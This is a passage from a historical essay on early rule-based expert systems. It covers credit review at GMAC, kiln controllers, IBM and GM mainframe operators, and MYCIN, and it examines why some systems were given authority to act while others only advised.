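2. It concludes that the dealer, and therefore GMAC, is at risk from having too much money tied up in used cars.
3. It associates that risk with a remedy, which is to sell off the stock.
4. It refines the remedy. Selling only the cars that the dealer has held for over 30 days, to wholesalers, may be enough.

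ANALYST produced the review reports but had no authority to make credit decisions. The credit analyst then recommended credit lines and ways to reduce the risk, and management adopted or changed each recommendation.

GMAC nevertheless installed it in all 230 of its American branches by December 1988, and analysts had completed 12,000 reviews with it when Hutson wrote. He expected it to save 55,000 hours a year on nearly 20,000 reviews, or about two and three-quarter hours each.

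ANALYST also depended on its users for some facts. Dealers prepared their own financial statements, which were prone to error and in a few cases deliberately misleading. A preliminary set of rules checked for missing or inconsistent figures. In one review that Hutson reproduces, a dealer had reported money due from the factory that exceeded GMAC's guideline of 3% of assets. The program used the lower figure and recommended that the analyst contact the dealer for an explanation.

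GMAC also had reason to keep people involved because it wanted better analysts as well as faster reviews. Promotions had left many branches with novices. Some were too lenient because they feared losing dealers to competitors, and others were so strict that they drove good dealers away. ANALYST therefore offered several layers of explanation, ranging from the next step to the accounting theory behind a question, and GMAC hoped to use it for training.

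### A mortgage system that nobody used

A large British building society, a type of mortgage lender, had a similar problem with human judgement. Too many of its borrowers were defaulting. Branch managers could accept or reject applicants almost freely within certain guidelines, so head office found it hard to control quality. Hewlett-Packard and the University of Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute built an expert system called X-MATE to assess the applications.

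According to Kingston's *X-MATE*, the developers realised that the lender's specialists looked for reasons to refuse a mortgage. X-MATE therefore compared each applicant with three typical bad risks: people who were undisciplined with money, people whose income was likely to fall, and people who never intended to pay. For instance, an applicant who was about to become self-employed and expected a large rise in income counted as a high risk, because the income might not materialise. Each resemblance added to a total risk score.

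X-MATE first scored the application form. If the score passed a threshold, it applied rules that used the results of an automated credit search. If the score passed a second threshold, it had the user check documents from the applicant. The building society could adjust the scores at which X-MATE would refer or reject an application. As with the Credit Assistant's control panel, managers could therefore change how the system treated cases without rewriting its rules.

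The developers tested X-MATE on applications from the previous few years, using only the rules for the form. The system identified some of the loans that had ended in repossession and did not advise rejecting any that borrowers were still repaying. These results are encouraging but cover only applicants whom a manager had accepted. Refused applicants had no repayment record, so the test could not measure how many of them would have been good borrowers.

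Kingston reported that X-MATE was complete but that the building society was not using it because of an internal restructuring. That reason is unrelated to the size of a mortgage or the quality of the rules, and it fits Gill's finding that managerial problems put many early systems out of use. Branch managers kept making the decisions, and X-MATE stayed at the lowest level of authority, demonstration. Kingston doesn't say whether a manager could have overruled a rejection if the system had been used. The word "advisor" in its full name, Expert Mortgage Arrears Threat Advisor, suggests so, but the project was meant to limit managers' discretion.

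### Whether the size of the loan explains it

The clearest contrast is consistent with a division by size, since AA could approve the purchase of a rug, while an analyst and then management considered a dealer's credit. The leasing company AT&T Capital also fits this pattern. In 1992 it began work on systems to automate credit decisions in its "small-ticket" business, its term for smaller deals. *Automating credit and collections decisions at AT&T Capital Corporation* (1997) reports that these systems came to make 73% of the small-ticket business's credit-granting decisions automatically, covering $685 million of new transactions a year.

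But size can't explain why AA gained authority while it was still judging the same kind of card charge. It also leaves out how often and how quickly a company has to decide. GMAC's 400 analysts did nearly 20,000 reviews a year, about one a week each. Each review took hours, so having a manager read the result added relatively little time. At American Express, reviewing every unusual charge meant keeping authorizers available at all hours while customers waited in shops.

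Small loans are usually more numerous and urgent than large ones, so these cases can't fully separate the effect of size from that of volume. The sample is also skewed towards lenders who were willing to talk. Kingston remarks that many companies, particularly in Britain, were reluctant to admit that they used such systems. The Credit Assistant's control panel is the best evidence for a separate effect of volume, because it was designed to widen the program's authority when the number of cases rose, even if the accounts were no smaller. A shortage of people to review cases gave lenders a reason to hand some to a program, and the size of the possible loss probably limited which ones they handed over.

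## Industrial systems that controlled equipment and those that only advised

Some industrial expert systems controlled equipment directly. From 1980, the Danish cement-plant builder F. L. Smidth sold a rule-based program that adjusted the fuel supply to a kiln without human approval. IBM built another that issued commands to a mainframe. Other industrial systems of the period only advised people on what might be wrong with a plant or what might lie underground.

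A cement kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute. Ground limestone, clay and sand enter at the upper end and move slowly towards a flame at the lower end, emerging after three or four hours as clinker, which the plant grinds into cement. UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper by an F. L. Smidth engineer, explains why earlier attempts to computerise kilns had failed. Nobody could directly measure conditions in the burning zone, the hottest part of the kiln, and the clinker reflected them only after a long delay. A mathematical model of the whole kiln was also too complex to be practical.

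Skilled operators ran kilns without such a model, so F. L. Smidth copied their methods. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, traces the idea to early experiments with a rule-controlled steam engine and to a 1972 textbook for kiln operators. Under one of the textbook's rules, the operator should reduce the fuel slightly if the kiln's temperatures are normal but its exhaust contains too little oxygen. If everything is normal, the operator should do nothing but avoid becoming overconfident.

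### Another 148 litres of fuel an hour

The UNIDO paper works through a simplified controller that uses two measurements, free lime and torque. Free lime is lime that has not combined with the other ingredients, and too much of it means the clinker is underburnt. Torque is the load on the motor that turns the kiln. It usually rises as the burning zone gets hotter, so the controller checks whether it is rising, steady or falling.

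A full cycle goes like this:

1. The computer reads both values every ten seconds, and every ten minutes it evaluates the state of the kiln.
2. It works out how well the readings fit each description. In the example free lime is 1.1%, which counts as high to a degree of 0.85 and as normal to a degree of 0.07. The torque is steady to a degree of 0.75 and falling to a degree of 0.08.
3. It compares the kiln with nine situations, one for each combination of high, normal or low lime with rising, steady or falling torque. The lower of the two degrees determines how strongly each rule applies.
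4. It multiplies each rule's fuel change by that degree and adds up the results.
5. It changes the fuel supply by the total and adjusts the air to match. Then the cycle starts again.

Only four of the nine situations match at all:

| Free lime | Torque | Degree of match | Change in the rule (litres/hour) | Contribution (litres/hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Steady | 0.75 | +150 | +113 |
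| High | Falling | 0.08 | +300 | +24 |
| Normal | Steady | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | Falling | 0.07 | +150 | +11 |

The controller therefore adds 148 litres of fuel an hour.

An ordinary rule either applies or doesn't. If the plant defined high lime as anything above 1%, then with steady torque a reading of 1.01% would add the full 150 litres and a reading of 0.99% would add nothing, so a kiln hovering around 1% would get repeated abrupt corrections. Several fuzzy rules can apply partly at once, so the correction changes gradually with the reading. The degree of 0.85 measures how well the word "high" describes a lime reading the controller already has. Such degrees are not probabilities like those in PROSPECTOR.

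F. L. Smidth could also limit the size of each correction. The patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990) describes a different simplified controller that adjusts coal according to the oxygen in the exhaust. At 1.21% oxygen, slightly below normal, it cuts the coal by 0.105 tonnes an hour. The program limits any single change to 0.5 tonnes an hour.

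### When the operator took over

According to Ostergaard and Gadeberg, F. L. Smidth's controllers could usually run a kiln 85–90% of the time. In a plant that never stopped, operators would be in charge for an average of two and a half to three and a half hours a day. Operators also started the kiln by hand and switched the controller on when production reached 70–100% of its normal level.

Jantzen writes that during normal running the operator decided whether manual or automatic control would give better results, which could cause conflicts. The operator therefore had to recognise when the kiln was in a state the rules did not cover.

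This could be difficult, because the same reading can mean opposite things. Falling torque usually means the burning zone is cooling, but the UNIDO paper warns that a fast drop can also mean the material there has melted. In that case, if the latest lime figure was still normal, the simplified rules would add up to 150 litres of fuel an hour to a kiln that was already too hot. An operator who noticed the problem would have to ignore the torque and take over.

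Ostergaard and Gadeberg note that staff usually measured clinker quality, one of the controller's inputs, by hand. The controller could still act on its own between samples, so a program could have decision authority without being fully automatic.

In 1980 F. L. Smidth had only a few kilns running this way, as an experiment. The UNIDO paper says the computer was certainly no better than an experienced operator, but could take over much of the dull routine work. Later reports are more favourable. *Expert supervision and control of a large-scale plant* (King, 1992) describes a system of nine fuzzy programs at a cement works, four of which controlled the kiln and its cooler. Since 1985 the system had improved productivity and energy use by about 4–5% compared with manual control.

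Britain's Blue Circle developed a competing controller, LINKman. *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT* (Haspel, 1992) reports installations in 42 plants, so LINKman had moved beyond trials. Its payback time is less certain. *Expert systems go on‐line at Blue Circle* (Taunton, 1986) said it could be as little as six months, while *Fielded Applications of the LINKman expert control system* (Taunton, Potts and Haspel, 1990) put the usual time at under three months.

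An Indonesian plant took longer to recover its costs. According to a case study from P2 InfoHouse, the system cost $375,000 and saved about $350,000 a year in power and fuel. Those savings alone would take almost 13 months to cover the cost, but the case study gives a payback period of less than a year, so it presumably also counts the plant's 9% gain in capacity. Most of these figures come from people who built or sold the systems, but they suggest that the controllers were at least good enough for plants to keep buying them.

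### Whether a kiln controller was an expert system

Kiln controllers fit the definition of an expert system used here, because they apply explicit rules taken from specialists. Contemporaries did not call them expert systems at first, but increasingly did so. The UNIDO paper uses only the term "fuzzy control", whereas Ostergaard and Gadeberg credit the "Expert System approach" for the controller's success. Taunton and colleagues call LINKman a real-time rule-based expert system. A later history of kiln control, in *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process*, still separates fuzzy control from rule-based expert systems. It dates the first fuzzy experiments to 1978 and the first rule-based expert system for kilns to 1982.

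D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, found no commonly accepted definition of an expert system among British companies, although most practitioners still looked for an explicit representation of practical knowledge. A kiln controller meets that standard. It fits the Butler Cox Foundation's definition less well, because that definition requires a system to produce inferences "for the user", and a kiln controller mostly sends its output to a valve. Excluding controllers for that reason would make expert systems look more advisory than they were.

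### IBM's night operator

Large IBM mainframes of the 1980s needed a team of operators to watch console messages and type commands in response. YES/MVS, an expert system IBM developed at its Yorktown research centre, did part of this job. It read the messages, requested more information and could issue commands to MVS, the mainframe's operating system.

*An Expert Systems Approach to Realtime, Active Management of a Target Resource* (Klein, 1985) describes JESQ, the part Klein wrote. It managed the disk space where jobs wait before, during and after processing. If that space runs out, the operators have to restart the system, which can inconvenience every user for a long time. JESQ combined different operators' preferred methods of freeing space.

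In one of Klein's examples, a user named Dave has left a million lines of output in the queue. JESQ's remedies include letting a printer accept longer jobs and taking the main processor offline so that no new jobs can start. It also prompts Dave to deal with his output. When he has done nothing after ten minutes, it copies the job to tape and removes it from the queue.

JESQ's rules determined what needed doing, and separate tables determined which commands the program could issue itself and which it could only recommend. Operators could change the setting. During the day JESQ only gave advice, so operators had to carry out its recommendations themselves. At night it was fully authorised and issued commands directly.

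Even then it left some things to people. It could alert an operator that a printer was offline, but someone had to go and check it. JESQ could have put Dave's job back automatically once space was available, but it might then have moved the job back and forth forever. Instead, it listed the job for the operator, who could ring Dave and ask whether he still needed it.

JESQ worked less well when it only advised. It could produce recommendations faster than an operator could carry them out, so some were out of date by the time anyone acted. Several recommendations about the same printer might pile up on the screen. If an operator ignored one, Klein couldn't tell whether the advice was wrong or the operator was busy. These problems made it harder to test the program in advisory mode before letting it act.

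Klein tested JESQ on the real mainframe, partly by filling the queue with jobs and disabling important devices. Most of its actions worked as the operators wanted, and the operations staff liked the program. But he had too little data for a formal evaluation, so no measured error rate explains why IBM trusted it at night.

General Motors based Expert Operator on a second version of YES/MVS and ran it at its research laboratories, where the computer centre produced more than 60,000 console messages a day. Chekaluk, Finkel and colleagues (1989) explain in *Expert Operator* that the staff could put each type of problem in advisory mode or in active mode, in which the system acted by itself. New rules went into use in advisory mode almost immediately, and the first ones became active a few months later. By 1989 all but the newest rules were active, and the system ran unattended at weekends.

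Some of Expert Operator's actions were fairly drastic. Every three minutes it checked the queue of jobs whose instructions the mainframe was about to read. The mainframe normally read them so quickly that the queue was empty, so Expert Operator deleted any job that had waited more than a minute. If a faulty program kept resubmitting itself, Expert Operator stopped it before it could fill the system.

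When several remedies were available, a rule ranked them first by the severity of the problem they addressed, then by how likely they were to work, and finally by how little disruption they would cause. Disruption mattered only for breaking ties, so General Motors was not simply restricting the program to harmless actions.

General Motors widened its system's authority as people gained experience with each rule, much as XCON's supporters had hoped would happen with configurations. IBM varied its system's authority by time of day, although the rules stayed the same. Klein doesn't give IBM's reason. Fewer people were probably using the mainframe at night, so a mistake would have inconvenienced fewer of them. There may also have been fewer operators available to read advice, which resembles the explanation for American Express's control panel.

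### Too many alarms

ESCORT, from the British consultancy PA Computers and Telecommunications, was designed to help operators in process plants deal with alarms. Kingston reports that a fairly sophisticated plant could produce an alarm every three or four minutes, and that about 80% were either false or the result of a fault elsewhere. In an eight-hour shift, an operator would therefore get 120 to 160 alarms, of which perhaps 24 to 32 identified a real fault at its source.

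ESCORT's model of the plant represented each component and its connections. If a pump failed, the flow, pressure and temperature further along the line might all trigger alarms. ESCORT could work out which alarms the failed pump would cause and list the pump as one fault instead of three. It then used rules from experienced operators to rank the faults by urgency, and the operator decided what to do about them.

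BP was installing ESCORT at its butadiene plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, when Kingston described it in 1989. ESCORT's purpose was clearly advisory, but Kingston gives no results from use, so it is unclear from his account whether it helped operators find faults faster or whether they trusted its ranking enough to leave the lower items for later.

### Wells and ore

The Dipmeter Advisor helped interpret data from oil wells. Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, lowered an instrument into a well to measure how steeply the surrounding rock layers sloped and in which direction. Changes in the slope with depth could reveal a fault or an old river channel, and therefore where oil might have collected. The program looked for these patterns using about 90 rules, drawn mainly from Al Gilreath, one of the company's best interpreters.

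The program worked in stages, and after each one the interpreter could delete, change or add conclusions. This let the interpreter correct a mistake before later conclusions depended on it. Schlumberger used the program in its own work, but Gilreath's method suited the American Gulf Coast better than regions with more complicated geology. Trained interpreters came to use the program mainly for its graphical displays. They remained responsible for the interpretation, and the oil company decided where to drill.

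PROSPECTOR, developed at the research institute SRI International, gave advice at an even earlier stage. It estimated how promising a site was by comparing it with models of different kinds of ore deposit. Its best-known trial was at Mount Tolman in Washington State, where a mining company had already found molybdenum and explored part of the area. PROSPECTOR used existing survey data to map where more ore was likely. Its developers reported in *Science* in 1982 that the company's later drilling had found hidden ore in an area the program rated highly.

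PROSPECTOR made that prediction before the drilling, but it was for a single site where people already knew there was some ore, so it is weak evidence of how often the program would be right in unexplored country. PROSPECTOR remained a research program, and people decided where to drill.

### Why a kiln and not a drill

Medical malpractice law didn't apply to any of these systems, so it can't explain why some controlled equipment and others only advised. Chemical and cement companies could both still face legal claims after an accident.

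The need for a quick decision also doesn't clearly separate the systems that controlled equipment from those that only advised. The simplified kiln controller checked the kiln every ten minutes, which left time for an operator to approve a correction. ESCORT dealt with alarms every three or four minutes but only gave advice. Klein describes two other systems that had to keep up with events but left the action to people: REACTOR, which diagnosed nuclear reactor accidents, and FALCON, which traced faults in chemical plants. Their developers had tested both only on simulators. Speed does help explain why JESQ was better at acting than advising, and why nobody needed to automate a decision about drilling, which could wait a day.

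The consequences of an error better fit the split between control and advice, as long as we count those of a single action rather than the worst that could happen to the equipment. A badly run kiln can suffer serious damage, but one small change in fuel is unlikely to cause it. A company that drills in the wrong place can't get the money back, and a wrong diagnosis during a reactor accident could do far more harm.

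Ostergaard and Gadeberg describe kiln start-ups as a period of considerable risk. Operators kept control of them for years, which is consistent with the cost explanation. But F. L. Smidth then extended the controller to start-ups, partly because a smoother start could prevent damage, so the risk that had delayed automation was also a reason for it. In the company's test on a kiln producing 3,000 tonnes a day, operators still preheated the kiln, which could take up to 30 hours after a long stop. The program then took over at about a third of normal production and gradually raised the fuel, feed and speed.

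Limits on each action made control safer. The cap on coal changes kept kiln corrections small, and IBM's tables could stop particular commands from running automatically. But the engineers chose these limits, so the limits partly resulted from the decision to let a program act. PA could presumably have let ESCORT take a few safe steps too, such as switching to a spare pump.

A better way to divide these systems is by whether small errors could be corrected. If the extra 148 litres of fuel an hour is too much, the kiln gets hotter, the torque rises and the free lime falls, and the same rules then reduce the fuel. Because the clinker responds slowly, this works only if each change is small enough to do little harm before the next measurement. JESQ also checked whether its remedies had worked, and restored a printer's normal limits when space was available again.

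A company using PROSPECTOR had no such second chance. If the program rated a good site poorly and the company went elsewhere, nobody would drill there and discover the mistake. The company would learn that a highly rated site was bad only after paying to drill it.

Self-correction doesn't explain every case. Expert Operator deleted jobs, and running the rules again would not bring them back. For these deletions, the deciding factors were more likely that losing a job did only modest harm and that everyone else's work needed protection.

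Some expert systems for kilns only gave advice. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance* describes five such programs for a cement kiln, based on observations of operators and the same 1972 textbook rules that had inspired F. L. Smidth. Their developers ran each program on data already recorded from the kiln and compared its advice with what the operators had done. Small errors tended to be revealed and corrected in this process too, but the programs couldn't control the fuel because they worked from old records. To do what F. L. Smidth's controller did, they would have needed live measurements, a connection to the kiln's controls and a plant willing to use them.

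## How MYCIN chose antibiotics and why it was never installed

Outside experts judged that MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, chose antibiotics about as well as Stanford's own specialists. Yet no hospital ever used it routinely. Its developers gave more ordinary reasons for this than the fear of lawsuits that popular accounts often blame. One was that nobody had connected the program to the data it needed, a problem that also kept the advisory kiln programs from controlling the fuel supply.

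A doctor who suspects a serious bacterial infection often has to choose a drug before knowing what caused it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book about the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, reports that a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism. Tests of which drugs work against it take a day or two. A very ill patient can't wait that long, so the doctor has to judge from early clues whether the infection needs treatment, which organisms might be responsible, which drugs would probably work and which of those suits the patient.

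Many doctors chose antibiotics poorly. In one hospital study that the chapter cites, a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients given antibiotics or similar drugs. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

### A consultation

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces an example consultation about Fred Braun, a 55-year-old patient. Bacteria have grown in a sample of his blood, but the laboratory has not yet identified them.

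MYCIN's backward chaining started from a top rule, which was roughly that if some organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, traces how this one rule leads to a question for the doctor:

1. To apply the top rule, MYCIN has to establish whether an organism needs treatment. Another rule makes that depend on whether the organism is causing significant disease.
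2. Several rules bear on significance. Under one of them, an organism from a part of the body that is normally sterile is probably significant, so MYCIN needs to know where the sample came from.
3. No rule can infer where a sample came from, so MYCIN puts the question to the doctor.

In Braun's case, the doctor answers that the sample is blood. Blood is normally sterile, so this is evidence that the bacteria are significant. MYCIN then applies its other rules.

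For laboratory facts such as the organism's identity, MYCIN asked the doctor first, because a laboratory report is better than an inference, and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether the bacteria had merely contaminated the sample, it tried its rules first and asked the doctor only as a last resort.

Braun's doctor doesn't know which bacteria are present, but can report that they are rod-shaped and Gram-negative, meaning they react in a particular way to a standard dye. The doctor also suspects that they entered the blood from the gut, and enters a certainty of 6 out of 10 for this answer. Braun has a fever but no burns. After 50 or 60 questions, MYCIN lists *E. coli*, *Enterobacter* and two entries for *Klebsiella* as the organisms to treat.

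The doctor could type WHY instead of answering a question, and could repeat the command to trace a minor question back to the decision about treatment. In another of van Melle's examples, MYCIN requests a detail about how the laboratory prepared a culture. The first WHY brings up a rule that uses this detail to judge whether the organism is a contaminant. The second shows that contamination bears on whether there is significant disease, and the third shows that this bears on whether to treat.

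MYCIN depended on the doctor to notice nonsense. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, once told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this.

### Certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's rules supported their conclusions only to some degree, so an expert gave each rule a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 means the conclusion is definitely true, and −1 means it is definitely false. Zero means there is no evidence or the evidence is evenly balanced.

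The facts of a case had certainty factors too. In one of Shortliffe's examples, an organism is Gram-negative with a factor of 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and aerobic (it grows in oxygen) with 0.6. Under a rule with a factor of 0.8, an organism with all three features belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN takes the lowest of the three factors, 0.6, as its confidence that the rule's conditions hold. It multiplies this by 0.8, so the rule supports the conclusion with a factor of 0.48.

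Now suppose that a second rule, perhaps one about how the bacteria entered the body, supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combines two positive factors X and Y into a new factor Z by the formula

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

Here the combined certainty factor is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The first rule fell 0.52 short of certainty, and the second rule closed half of that gap. The order makes no difference, since starting with the second rule gives 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5, which is also 0.74.

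MYCIN treated a factor of 0.2 or less as no evidence. Two rules that each supported streptococcus with a factor of 0.1 would together reach only 0.19, too low to put it on the list of suspected organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, explains that the cutoff was meant to reduce the number of questions doctors were asked. A sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease, and without a cutoff the program would have pursued all of it.

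Certainty factors look like probabilities, but they work differently. One rule supports streptococcus with a factor of 0.7 if the bacteria are round, grow in chains and are Gram-positive on the dye test. If 0.7 were a probability, there would be a 30% chance that the organism was something else. But the expert may have no evidence against streptococcus, only incomplete evidence for it. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) describes this mismatch as the reason the team devised its own method.

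The formula treated each rule as separate evidence, so if two rules relied on related symptoms, MYCIN partly counted the same thing twice. Weak evidence could also add up to near certainty. Ten rules with a factor of 0.4 each would give a total of 0.994, and a rival organism with ten such rules would score just as high. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that the original attempt to justify the factors by probability theory was flawed. In practice, the factors mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated.

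This mattered less than one might expect, because MYCIN only had to identify the most likely organisms to treat, not rank them exactly. The team found that changing a rule's factor from 0.7 to 0.8 made little difference, and that experts needed only four or five levels of strength. Wyatt is more critical, pointing out that each rule's effect depended on which others were present, which made large rule sets hard to maintain. He adds that since 1988 researchers have been able to calculate with proper probabilities in complicated networks of evidence. These are good reasons not to copy MYCIN's method today, but they don't explain why nobody installed the system, since its advice was good anyway.

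### Choosing the drug

Once MYCIN had identified the bacteria that might be causing an infection, it looked up the drugs for each one. For the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, Shortliffe gives a list based on samples from Stanford's hospital. Colistin, polymyxin and gentamicin each had a 96% chance of working in a laboratory test, carbenicillin 65% and sulfisoxazole 64%. If the laboratory had tested the patient's own bacteria, MYCIN used those results instead.

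The early version that Shortliffe describes treated drugs within five percentage points of each other as equal. It then compared them by the experts' ratings of their general merits, which put gentamicin first for *Pseudomonas*. But if the patient was already receiving a drug that might well work, MYCIN didn't require a change.

MYCIN also favored using fewer drugs. If the first-choice drug for one organism was almost as good against a second organism as that organism's own first choice, the patient could receive one drug for both. Other rules then excluded drugs that were unsuitable for the patient. For example, they excluded tetracycline for children whose bones and teeth were still developing, and several drugs for patients with meningitis. If these rules excluded a drug, MYCIN went back to the list for another.

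For Fred Braun, MYCIN recommended gentamicin alone, which covered all four entries on the list, at 119 milligrams every eight hours for ten days. MYCIN calculated the dose at 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, so Braun must have weighed 70 kilograms. It added a warning to change the dose if his kidneys failed.

### Ten cases and 800 judgements

The Stanford team tested MYCIN three times. In each of the first two trials, specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with bacteria in their blood, and overall approval was about 75%. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why this figure was hard to interpret. The reviewers knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter than with a colleague. Also, nobody knew what score a human expert would have received.

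The third trial was designed to find out. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues first published in a medical journal in 1979, describes the trial. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases, and so did eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. The treatment the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

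Eight specialists from other institutions then evaluated the prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. The specialists did not know who had written each prescription or that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, each specialist first recommended a treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. With ten cases and ten prescribers, the eight specialists made 800 judgements, 80 for each prescriber.

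| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Share | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
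| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and with ten cases that lead is far too small to show that it was better. The results are good evidence that it performed at the specialists' level and well above the student's.

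Second-hand accounts often get these scores wrong. Some give MYCIN 69%, but its score of 52 out of 80 is 65%. Others compare it with a human range of 42.5% to 62.5%, which covers only the five faculty specialists; the range for all nine human prescribers was 30% to 62.5%. The 75% from the earlier trials isn't comparable with the human scores, because those trials concerned a different kind of infection and the reviewers knew they were judging a computer. In the 1984 book, *The Problem of Evaluation* nevertheless compares that 75% with the ratings of Stanford's faculty, and *Major Lessons from This Work* describes the meningitis cases as randomly selected, although the physician had picked them for variety and difficulty.

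Many of the rejections behind MYCIN's 65% rating came from disagreements among the evaluators, so the figure does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. In all ten cases, its drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. In one case, MYCIN and four evaluators prescribed penicillin alone. The other four evaluators preferred to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Any prescriber who chose penicillin alone would therefore have lost half the ratings for that case.

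So nobody could have scored close to 100%, and no specialist in the study would have met a hospital requirement of 90% approval. Expert approval was also an imperfect guide to whether a treatment would work. The top-rated human missed a treatable organism in one case, while the lowest-rated faculty specialist missed none. In another case, most evaluators agreed with MYCIN's recommendation of tuberculosis drugs, but two rejected it.

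Checking whether the drugs would have worked is not enough, because a doctor can pass that test by prescribing too much. Neither the county hospital's doctors nor MYCIN missed anything, but MYCIN was more selective. The doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The trial was a comparison on paper. No patient received a drug because MYCIN recommended it, and no busy doctor had to use the program. Yu and colleagues said that researchers still needed to study whether doctors would accept it and how it would affect patients.

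### Why the team never installed it

Nobody carried out that study. The team had already stopped developing MYCIN when the results appeared in 1979. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, chapter 32 of the 1984 book, dates the end of active work to late 1978. The team then kept the program for demonstrations and student projects. Work on R1, later called XCON, was just beginning at that time, so the two systems, which people often compare, hardly overlapped.

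MYCIN was never installed partly because its team was breaking up and losing interest. The system needed to cover more kinds of infection, but Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, two of its infectious disease specialists, were leaving Stanford. The researchers had also found weaknesses in MYCIN's design that they preferred to address in a new system.

Money was short as well. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, medical funding agencies wanted a finished product they could send to hospitals. Other agencies accepted that more research was necessary, but the team couldn't persuade them to pay for both the medical work and the computer science. After the first three years, only the computer science got funding.

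According to Chapter 32, the researchers held back mainly because they were convinced doctors wouldn't use MYCIN, rather than for these reasons. The system was fully working, and the team could have tried it on patients with relatively little extra effort.

Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. The studies showed that many of them needed help, but doctors who don't know they are prescribing badly have no reason to seek advice.

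Getting the advice was also a lot of work. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to dozens of questions, many of them about laboratory results already on other computers at Stanford. When MYCIN's computer was busy, it paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes or an hour. A doctor who wanted a second opinion could telephone a specialist instead.

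The computer was another obstacle. MYCIN ran on SUMEX, a shared research machine that couldn't give doctors a reliable service. The team considered linking SUMEX to the laboratory's computers but lacked the resources, and a link would not have made it any more dependable. Giving MYCIN its own computer was unrealistic because the program was so large. The researchers could have rewritten it in another programming language, but colleagues had just done this with a chemistry program, so they knew it would take a lot of work by someone who understood the code intimately. They would have done it only if they had been sure that people would use the result.

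The retyping resulted from a choice the team made at the start. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they originally planned a program to monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn them about inappropriate antibiotics. It would have drawn its data from three separate computers, in the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. The researchers realised that such a monitor would first need expertise in antibiotics, and that they could build that expertise into a consultation program that got its facts from the doctor. In the short term, this spared them from linking the three computers.

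Building MYCIN as a program that doctors consulted, rather than as a monitor, helped its developers get it working quickly, but doctors had to move data from one computer to another. MYCIN could also help only the doctors who chose to consult it. A monitor could have warned those who didn't know anything was wrong with their prescriptions and who most needed help.

Even if a hospital had installed MYCIN in 1979, the system would soon have needed new rules. Yu and colleagues attributed part of its success to knowledge more recent than any textbook. For one of the meningitis cases, the best treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. But within five years a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN had no rules for these drugs. Someone with Axline's or Yu's knowledge would have had to keep updating it.

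The builders published this account some years after the event. They mainly predict that doctors would have rejected MYCIN, but they never tested this on a ward. Some doctors might have tolerated the wait when treating a very sick patient at three in the morning with no specialist available. Still, the account is fairly convincing. The builders had little to gain from admitting that they had lost interest, or had been naive to think good advice was enough to get a program adopted. The practical obstacles they describe are also specific, and several would have applied whatever doctors thought of computers.

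### The liability explanation

Chapter 32 doesn't list liability among the reasons MYCIN stayed in the laboratory, although the popular explanation is that nobody knew who would be responsible if it recommended the wrong drug.

Two passages in the team's own writing could have encouraged the popular belief that legal concerns kept MYCIN out of hospitals, though it is hard to say where that belief began. Yu and colleagues listed "issues of cost and legal implications" among the questions that still needed answers. A reader who later learned that no hospital had adopted MYCIN might easily have assumed that the legal question was the reason. *Major Lessons from This Work* also discusses legal liability, but as a reason for doctors to want explanations. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent, so a program that recommends drugs should be able to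 explain its reasoning. This is an argument for the WHY command, and it is an argument against installing MYCIN only if the program's explanations were inadequate.

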